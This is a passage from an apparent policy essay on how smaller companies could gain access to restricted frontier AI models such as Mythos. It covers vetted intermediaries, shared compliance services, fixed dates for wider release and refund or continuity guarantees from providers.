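Companies that need a restricted model only occasionally could go through an intermediary. A small software maker could hire an approved security firm to scan its code with Mythos and report the flaws. The software maker would avoid nearly all the compliance cost, and only people Anthropic has vetted would use the model. This arrangement doesn't help a startup that wants to build the model into its own product, because Anthropic doesn't yet let an approved firm's customers use the model directly. Intermediaries could also charge high prices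 if only a few get approval, and a small security firm might have to buy help from a direct competitor.

Shared compliance services would help companies that need regular access. Suppose twenty firms like the smaller one in the example paid for a joint service that checked their staff, managed their devices and kept their records. If it cost $400,000 a year, four times what one firm would spend alone, each would pay $20,000. Compliance and the regional surcharge would then come to 2% of revenue instead of 6%. A trade association or a cloud company could run the service. The main difficulty would be getting providers and officials to accept the service's checks. A mistake or break-in at the service could also expose all twenty firms.

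Fixed dates for wider release would help more companies than any of these measures, because companies would not have to apply to benefit. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it could promise wider access only "in the coming weeks". With a fixed date, a startup could have planned its own launch and told customers when to expect the new model. A fixed date also limits how long favoured companies can profit from being on the list, even if officials chose them badly. The government could still postpone a release if it found a serious danger, as long as it gave a new date and a reason.

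A general release date makes less sense for models such as Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber, which their developers never intended to sell to everyone. Their providers could instead commit to opening applications within, say, three months of giving the model to the first partners. That would be half the time Anthropic took, and would still give operating-system makers and other critical suppliers a head start.

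None of this would prevent another sudden withdrawal. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Governments and very large customers might manage that, but a company earning $2 million has nothing comparable to offer. It could more realistically ask its provider for a refund during an outage and a promise to keep the previous model running. In June the previous model was more useful than a refund, because Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout the ban.
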